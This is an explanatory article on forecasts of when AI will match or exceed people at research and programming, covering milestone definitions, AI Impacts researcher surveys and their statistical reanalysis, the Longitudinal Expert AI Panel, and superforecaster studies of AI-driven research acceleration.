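# Estimating how long until AI outperforms people at research and programming

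## What exactly is being estimated

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The estimates with the widest consequences concern scientific and technical research and computer programming, and the level is usually that of the best people in the field, or somewhat higher. Forecasters' dates differ by decades, partly because they disagree about the technology and partly because they are predicting different events that go by similar names. Comparing the dates therefore requires defining the events first.

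### Why research and programming

AI research differs from a job like reading X-rays because its product is better AI. If AI takes over reading X-rays, the work gets cheaper and little else changes. If AI takes over AI research, the next generation of AI should arrive sooner and do the research better, which brings forward the generation after that. AI that can read X-rays, drive lorries or look for new drugs would also come earlier.

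The idea is older than any of the present forecasting methods. The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, imagined a machine good enough to design a better one, after which people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. The better-known version came six years later, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. There Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The argument contains no date, and the one Good attached to it was wrong: more probable than not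 within the twentieth century. (Good also expected the machine to consist largely of artificial neural circuitry, which has held up a good deal better.)

Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. A machine that was bad at law and poetry but excellent at designing machines would start the same loop. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, narrowed the target to AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advance. He called this PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", and it could be a single system or a collection of specialised ones. More ideas would lead to more and better AI systems, which would produce more ideas. On Karnofsky's account, computers already contribute to innovation but don't close this loop,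 because some steps still need people, and the number of people grows slowly.

The definition does not specify how much faster research would become. Automating every research activity might double the rate of progress or multiply it by a hundred.

PASTA also covers all of science, including the parts that need laboratories, patients and factories. AI research is a much smaller target. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Writing and debugging code makes up much of the design stage, which is why forecasters focus so much on programming, but it is only one part of the work. Nearly all AI research happens on computers, so machines could plausibly take it over well before they take over biology. The two therefore need separate forecasts, although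 anyone who believes in the feedback loop will expect automating AI research to speed up the automation of biology. Chan and colleagues think at least some acceleration is plausible, but say that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could dampen it.

### The milestones

Five milestones recur in the forecasts. In rough order of difficulty:

| Milestone | The point at which |
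|---|---|
| Automated coder | a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | a company would rather rely on the AI alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
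| Full automation of labour | machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people |

The upper three are stages in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The lower two come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

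The test for an automated coder compares a company that has only AI with a company that has only human engineers. The milestone can be reached without any company running this experiment. The share of code that AI writes is poor evidence on its own that it has been reached. Chan and colleagues report that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Even a company that got 95% of its code from AI could fail the test, if every project would stop without engineers to write the other 5%.

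A superhuman AI researcher must also have research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. The AI Futures Project treats this as a separate requirement because faster coding lets a laboratory set up experiments more quickly, but they still have to run on a limited stock of chips. Past some point, extra coding speed only makes the queue of experiments longer. To reach the milestone, AI must choose experiments at least as well as the best human researcher. AI may not necessarily master coding and research taste in the order the table lists them. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, though only on tasks whose answers the testers could check.

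Top-expert-dominating AI extends the comparison from AI research to law, medicine, strategy and all other work that people do by thinking. This is what the AI Futures Project means by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that other forecasters use for several different things. The group admits that its extrapolation from skill at AI research to skill at everything is very rough. Its model has a further stage, superintelligence, at which the gap between AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

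HLMI also covers manual work and requires machines to do it more cheaply than people. One task in the survey was installing the electrical wiring in a new house. A machine that could out-think every electrician might still be unable to do that, or might do it at ten times the cost, so superintelligence could come before HLMI. The definition exempts only work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Full automation of labour has the same exemption and standard, but applies them to whole occupations rather than single tasks.

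### Feasibility, adoption and cost

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. They attribute much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to differences in which of these people mean. HLMI and full automation of labour both concern capability. Respondents to the questionnaire were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". A single task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not it would choose to. Under these definitions, full automation of labour could be reached while most people still go to work.

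How much this matters depends on the question. Someone forecasting unemployment has to estimate adoption across the economy, which is slow and uneven. The feedback loop requires adoption only at a few AI companies, whose staff build the tools and have strong reasons to use them immediately.

Cost is easy to overlook because some definitions include it and others do not. Suppose an AI matched the best living chemist, but an hour of its work used $10,000 worth of computing. It would meet the chemistry standard for top-expert-dominating AI, which concerns only quality, but not the standard for HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. Cost matters indirectly for the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher, since a company deciding whether it would rather keep the AI or its human workers would presumably consider it.

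### The same survey, 69 years apart

The wording of a question can move the forecast date by decades. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

The two definitions hardly differ. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. On that reading, full automation of labour should arrive no later than HLMI. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), different people answered the two questions, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for full automation, so no respondent had to reconcile the two dates. The gap between the two dates was more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys as well.

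Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of obstacles to automation. Some people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Some may also have answered about adoption, although the question told them to leave it out. This is an easy mistake to make, and Sarma and colleagues also describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

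Neither 2047 nor 2116 can stand alone as the year in which AI researchers expect machines to overtake people, because the answer depends on how the question is worded. Agreeing on definitions would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### How to read a forecast

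A careful forecast is a probability spread over many dates. Forecasters usually report it by its 10%, 50% and 90% points, the dates by which they think the event has that chance of having happened. The 50% point is the median. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the 10% point for the automated coder at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90% point at 2085. (By the following spring Lifland's median had moved to mid-2030.)

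The points are unevenly spaced, with five years between the first two and more than fifty between the last two. Progress can only be so much faster than expected, because the event can't happen earlier than now, but a stubborn obstacle could delay it by almost any amount. Lifland's median of 2032 meant even odds that the event would come before or after that year, not that Lifland expected it in 2032. An automated coder in 2029 or 2045 would have been well within the forecast.

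A long late tail also pulls the mean date past the median. If the dates 2028, 2030, 2032, 2040 and 2090 are equally likely, the median is 2032 and the mean is 2044. Changing the last date to 2190 raises the mean to 2064 but leaves the median unchanged. If there is any chance that the event never happens, the mean is not finite. When some respondents answered "never" or "infinity", Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years and found that their results did not depend on the figure chosen. Averaging the dates would have given a useless result, so they averaged the probabilities for each year and read the median off the resulting curve.

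Many forecasts are also conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Before that, the group's written materials implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. The survey's HLMI question has a similar but milder condition, that science continues undisturbed.

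There is a decent reason to make forecasts conditional on no intervention. Whether a technology is possible by 2030 and whether governments will hold it back are separate questions, and a single date that combines them is hard to use, especially for a government deciding whether to act. But the condition makes the dates earlier than they would be in a plain prediction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of some milestone by 2030 if nobody intervenes, and a 25% chance that somebody intervenes firmly enough to rule that out. The plain chance is then three-quarters of 60%, or 45%, so the median date moves from before 2030 to after it.

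### Doubling times and compute

Forecasters often describe growth by its doubling time. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. Small changes in the doubling time can greatly change a forecast. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. Over three years, the time horizon would grow about 93-fold at the 5.5-month rate and 512-fold at the 4-month rate.

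Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each running at 10^15 operations a second for a hundred days, perform a little under 10^26 operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the operations, a training run of 10^26 operations counts as 3 × 10^26 of effective compute.

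That sum depends on what counts as "the same ability". Measuring how much compute an algorithm has saved requires deciding when two models are equally capable, and different tests can give different answers. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and adds that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability looks increasingly doubtful. Its website now shows progress on an index of capability by default.

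Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, as opposed to training the final model. If each test takes 1,000 chips for a day, a laboratory with 20,000 chips for experiments can run twenty tests a day, no matter how many automated researchers it has.

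## Asking AI researchers in large surveys

The most direct way to estimate a date is to ask AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking nearly the same questions each time. The 2023 survey produced the dates 2047 and 2116.

### Who answered

According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the first two rounds went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. They drew 352 and 738 responses. For 2023 the organisers added three more conferences and a journal. They looked up everyone who had published at any of the six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 92% of them, or 20,066 people. In a pilot, they offered payment to 1,003 people and no payment to another 1,003. After comparing the response rates, they offered everyone $50.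 About 1,600 messages bounced. Of the other 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

No respondent saw the whole questionnaire. The organisers showed most questions to a random subset of respondents, so that the survey could cover many topics while taking each person about 15 minutes. Each of the 39 tasks on the list, for example, got about 250 estimates. Because the split is random, each small group should resemble the full set of respondents, though its average is less precise.

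### Two forms of the same question

Half the respondents got every timing question in a fixed-years form, where they estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half got a fixed-probabilities form, where they estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both forms cover the same beliefs, so someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "50%" for 20 years in the first form and "20 years" for 50% in the second.

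The answers did not match. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulated the raw responses for HLMI before any processing:

| Question | 15th percentile | Median answer | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
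| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

People asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance gave a median answer of 20 years. When others were asked for the probability within fixed numbers of years, the median reached 50% only at 40 years. Grace and colleagues found the same doubling after processing the answers, 17 years versus 34, and the fixed-years question also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. One plausible reason is that mentioning "40 years" in the question suggests that the event could well be that far away.

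Respondents' answers within each row vary even more. For a 50% chance of HLMI, about one in seven said seven years or less, and about one in seven said fifty years or more.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance that the milestone arrives by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073. Because people answer about different years and different probabilities, the organisers can combine their answers only after fitting a full curve for each person, which shows the chance that the milestone has arrived by any given date.

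They use the gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves that start at zero today, climb, and level off towards 100%. Two numbers determine the shape of each curve. For each respondent, a computer tries different pairs of numbers and keeps the pair whose curve passes closest to the three points, meaning the curve with the smallest sum of squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities.

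The next step is to average the respondents' curves year by year to get a combined curve. The headline date is the year in which that curve crosses 50%. Suppose there are only three respondents, whose curves give 5%, 10% and 90% by 2040, and 30%, 95% and 100% by 2080. The combined forecast is then the mean, 35% by 2040 and 75% by 2080. The combined curve may not match any respondent's view. In this example, the first person thinks the milestone probably won't come by 2080, the second expects it between 2040 and 2080, and the third expects it by 2040.

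### What the researchers expected

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved one year in the six years to 2022 and then thirteen years in about sixteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The date for a 10% chance moved less, from 2029 to 2027. The thirteen-year shift is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues tested it among people who got the fixed-probabilities form and found a p-value of 0.0001. Inviting researchers from four more venues does not explain the shift either, since their opinions were much like those of researchers from NeurIPS and ICML.

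Predicted dates for full automation of labour also moved earlier, even in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, reports a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of full automation. In 2023, the median was 70 years.

The forecasts for single tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, and on average the dates moved one year earlier. The date for HLMI, the ability to do all tasks, moved thirteen years earlier. These shifts are hard to reconcile unless the respondents had changed their minds about everything that was not on the list. More likely, they did not work out the HLMI date from the tasks, and simply had a strong impression in 2023 that AI was moving fast.

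Respondents to the survey also said how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that pace gives a cruder estimate, a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 years to HLMI in the direct forecast. This calculation assumes steady progress, but 60% of the respondents said that their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, while 17% said the first half. If that acceleration continued, the wait would be shorter.

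### Programming and the job of AI researcher

Respondents expected AI to be able to do a good deal of programming soon. Their combined forecasts gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and at least a 50% chance that it could fine-tune a large language model without help (train an existing model further for some purpose) by then. They gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible for AI within ten years.

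In 2023, the typical respondent to Grace and colleagues' survey thought that AI would be able to carry out other people's research ideas long before it could take over an AI researcher's job. The predicted dates are plotted on two charts, one with an axis marked from 2025 to 2035 and the other from 2050 to 2150. The first chart includes finding and patching a security flaw and replicating a published machine learning paper. The second includes writing a machine learning paper and the occupation of AI researcher.

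The survey's question about AI researchers comes closest to describing the superhuman AI researcher, though it requires the machine to be cheaper than a person and does not mention the best researchers in the world. AI Impacts reported that respondents in 2023 expected the occupation to become automatable 25 years earlier than respondents had expected in 2022. It was also the only one of the four named occupations whose expected date was earlier than in 2016, while the dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople were later.

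This date warrants particular caution because whatever makes people give late dates for occupations probably affected it too. People also skipped this question most often, and 10% of those who saw it left it blank.

Opinion on what would happen next hardly changed. The survey described the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2016 and 2023, 29% of respondents thought this argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct. Another group, asked to assume that HLMI exists, gave a median 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up in technological progress within two years of its arrival and 80% within thirty. The typical respondent therefore expected machine research to speed up progress dramatically, but over decades.

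AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the fourth survey, from 2024. AI Impacts summed up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so researchers' estimates seem to have kept moving earlier. Even these answers are about two years old and may be out of date, since estimates shifted by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023.

### How much the arithmetic matters

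Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data using different methods at each step. The results changed little with the choice of curve-fitting method but much more with the choice of averaging method.

A gamma curve can pass through any two of a person's points but usually not all three, and some of the fits are terrible. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cuts the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to about one in 5,000. This is partly because the squared-gap rule treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%, although the same miss is a much larger change in belief near the ends of the scale. Adamczewski tried a rule that penalises those errors more heavily, and then a more flexible family of curves that always passes through all three points. Neither changed the combined forecast much.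 Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones had little effect on the average.

Replacing the mean with the median changes the forecast. In the example of three respondents above, the mean was 35% for 2040 and 75% for 2080, while the median is 10% for 2040 and 95% for 2080. Throughout the real data, the median also starts lower than the mean and ends higher. A minority of people with very short timelines pull the mean up in the early years, and a minority with very long timelines hold it down later. The median ignores how extreme either minority is, so its curve is steeper and implies more certainty about the date.

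Adamczewski also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, reasoning that HLMI and full automation of labour are the same question worded differently. The table compares the pooled result with a recalculation by the original method. The recalculation puts the 50% date for full automation at 2110 rather than the published 2116.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
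|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation alone, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled forecast reaches 80% earlier than either separate forecast because of the switch to the median, which is not affected by how far off the most sceptical respondents put the date. Pooling alone could not have done this, since a mean of the two curves must lie between them.

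No method of averaging is clearly right. The mean of probabilities barely changes when a low probability becomes ten times lower: the mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the mean of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%. A common alternative is to convert each probability to odds and take the geometric mean, which would give 3.2% and 1.0% for the same pairs. But a single answer of 0% makes that average zero, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and chose it for convenience.

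The case for pooling is stronger, though it depends on why the two questions got such different answers. Pooling makes sense if both answers are noisy measures of the same opinion. But if the people asked about occupations were thinking of adoption, pooling builds their misunderstanding into the combined estimate. Adamczewski argues for pooling on the practical ground that readers will pick one number anyway. Of seven academic articles that cited the 2023 survey and gave either date, six gave only the earlier one, for HLMI, and one gave both.

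Adamczewski's most useful change may be shading the middle half of the individual forecasts. The published charts have a narrow band around the combined curve, which shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. Readers can easily mistake it for the range of opinions. For 2048, Adamczewski's band runs from a 1% chance of full automation to a 60% chance. A quarter of the respondents gave a lower chance, and a quarter gave a higher one.

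### Objections and replies

Sensitivity to wording is the most damaging objection, because the survey's own results show it. Asking about fixed years instead of fixed probabilities doubles the estimated wait for HLMI, and asking about occupations instead of tasks adds 69 years. Both effects are larger than the thirteen-year shift in estimates between 2022 and 2023. Adamczewski notes that someone could reasonably conclude that the researchers have no stable opinion to measure.

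The organisers defend the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025. They say they test questions on people who think aloud as they answer, use several wordings to find out how much the wording matters, and report the differences. This does not make the 2047 estimate any firmer, but it does mean that the trend across rounds deserves more trust than the estimated dates themselves, since a bias from the wording should affect every round in roughly the same way.

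Who takes part may also skew the answers. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), an online summary of the results, objected that researchers who see little danger in AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Critics made a similar complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

A low response rate distorts a survey's result only if the people who don't reply would have answered differently from those who do, but the distortion can then be large. If the 15% who replied gave HLMI an average 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and the other 85% would have given it 30%, the average across everyone invited would be 33%.

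AI Impacts replies that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get a response rate of around 10%, and that a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. It also notes that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk. Of those who answered one question, 95% reached the end, so hardly anyone quit on seeing the questions about extinction. People who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else.

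These are good answers to the charge that worried people inflated the extinction figures. They are less relevant to the dates, because a researcher can be unworried about extinction and still expect HLMI in ten years. The best evidence on the dates suggests a bias in the opposite direction from the one critics suspect. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI considerably sooner than those who studied in North America. Correcting for that would make the combined date earlier, though probably not by much.

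Sarma and colleagues point out that people who believe in a field's potential are more likely to join it. Survey answers might therefore be too optimistic about what AI can do, even if every AI researcher responded.

The remaining objection is that knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to forecast it. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may lack general forecasting skill and may know little about the non-technical influences on progress. Few respondents had studied the subject closely, and only about 10% described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, have forecasting skill but usually know less about AI. Checking the survey's shorter-range dates against events is a fairer test of the researchers' judgement than arguing about their qualifications.

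AI Impacts replies that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to regulate a technology or speed it up is already relying on some view of the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. That is a decent reason to consult the survey. The organisers treat the figures as rough estimates and recommend more careful study rather than action on the exact numbers.

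### Smaller groups, closer to the question

Numerical questionnaires reveal little about respondents' reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) instead interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They came from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly, but disagreed about when.

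Field and colleagues report that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. There are at least two possible explanations. Company researchers work with models that outsiders have not seen, and may know how much those models already help. People who doubted rapid progress might also have chosen not to work at companies whose plans assume it. The 25 interviews cannot show which explanation matters more.

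AI Impacts invites people who have published at academic venues, so its surveys leave out company researchers whose work stays inside the company. If company researchers know more than outside researchers, the surveys give too little weight to the people best placed to answer. Several interviewees also worried about progress accelerating out of public view, in which case outside researchers would notice late and be slow to change their forecasts.

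People who work on the dangers of AI give much earlier dates. In February 2026, attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, answered a survey before the event. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the mean was 2034.

That is fourteen years earlier than the 2023 survey's 2047, but the two groups differ in more than their expertise. The safety leaders answered more than two years later, after much further progress. They were forecasting AGI, which on many definitions is a lower bar than HLMI. They are also a heavily selected group. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and someone who expected AGI in 2080 would have had much less reason to make a career of preventing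 that, or to attend the meeting.

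## Asking trained forecasters, panels and markets

AI Impacts chose respondents who had published on machine learning, regardless of their forecasting record. Forecasting tournaments and panels usually recruit at least some people for their past accuracy, or give more weight to the answers of accurate forecasters. Their organisers also collect written reasons, ask again as events unfold, and score the answers once the outcome is clear.

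The best-known forecasters of this kind are the superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most of them qualified by finishing a year among the most accurate 2% in a tournament held by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The rest qualified by being highly accurate on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The tournament's best performers stayed accurate for several years, so luck is unlikely to explain their record. But they earned that record forecasting geopolitics, not technology.

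### Scoring a forecast

A common scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 80%:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

A forecaster's record is their average score over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. One who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 90%, and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

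Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 until 2050, so every track record comes from questions that resolve sooner. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Events generally happened about as often as forecasters had predicted, though the researchers found systematic bias in some very important areas. This is decent evidence that such forecasts work over a year or two, but much weaker evidence that they work for the 2040s.

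### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest project of this kind is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute picked prominent people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, so this part of the panel still resembles a survey. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

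A new set of questions, called a wave, goes out each month. On many questions, panellists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates rather than a single number. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words in total explaining their answers.

Murphy and colleagues report what the median expert expected in 2025:

| Measure | Level when asked | Forecast for 2030 |
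|---|---|---|
| US work hours in which generative AI assists | 4.1% | 18% |
| US electricity that AI uses | 1% | 7% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% |

The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, only one of which had been solved at the time. (In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's model Claude.) A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

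Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation in the forecasts to individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. To illustrate an even split, suppose one expert thinks a quantity is equally likely to be 10 or 30, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 30 or 50. Each expert's possible values are 10 away from that expert's average, and the two averages, 20 and 40, are each 10 away from the overall average of 30. Someone who consulted only one of the experts would miss half of the total variation.

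The experts' professions do not explain the disagreement. Differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they disagreed, they expected slightly less progress.

Some of the panel's questions have no natural way to resolve, so the institute asks panellists to predict what the panel will say. One such question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The rapid scenario is the closest to what the heads of leading AI companies predict, and the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose it in 2030. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the institute changed the wording after a reader objected. The two are different because an expert who is sure that 23% of the panel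 will choose the rapid scenario may well think it has almost no chance of happening.

### The panel's forecasts in 2026

In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the panel gave dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

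The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Those years leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it, the experts' chance by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%, and the overall median falls somewhere in the late 2050s. This forecast is cautious because it is later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, even though its definition requires less than top-expert-dominating AI and excludes the manual work that HLMI includes. Part of the gap may come from how the question resolves, since a majority of panellists could take years to accept that AGI had arrived.

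Even so, superforecasters seem to have shortened their timelines considerably. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports on a tournament the institute ran in 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated and revised their forecasts over four months. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. Four years later, the panel's superforecasters gave about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, although on a different definition.

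The panel can also track how the same people change their minds, which AI Impacts' surveys cannot do because each uses a new sample. In 2025 and again in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer.

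The forecasts about programming are harder to accept. The institute asked about the time horizon for software tasks at an 80% success rate, which stood at 1.5 hours when the wave opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. Each increase is about 1.2 doublings, but the experts expected the first within eight months and allowed at least three years for the second. They may have had good reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions separately and not noticed that their answers implied one. Before the wave closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI models on long tasks, measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2028.

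Something similar happened in the fourth wave, in late 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. However, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five.

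### Could six years of progress fit into two?

Forecasts of AGI dates and coding scores don't show whether forecasters believe in the feedback loop from automated AI research. METR (2025) tested this in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

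This is a demanding standard, because growth compounds. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to increase by the same factor in two years. In the study, a hypothetical panel of experts would judge whether two models are equally capable, based on the models' economic value.

The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Both groups thought a rapid acceleration would most likely come from improvements made after a model's initial training, and neither expected the supply of physical computing power to speed up much.

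The participants then gave new estimates on the assumption that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. METR concludes that this one result would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. The experts may already have thought AI very likely to pass such a test, so the assumption changed little for them, or they may have thought that something else, such as a shortage of chips, would still hold progress back. Even assuming AI had achieved this result, both groups thought there was about an 80% chance that no such acceleration would come before 2029.

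A test of day-long research tasks hardly changed anyone's estimate, because many participants already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027. A consensus among specialists that AI could replace human researchers had a much larger effect. Given that consensus, the experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained far more sceptical.

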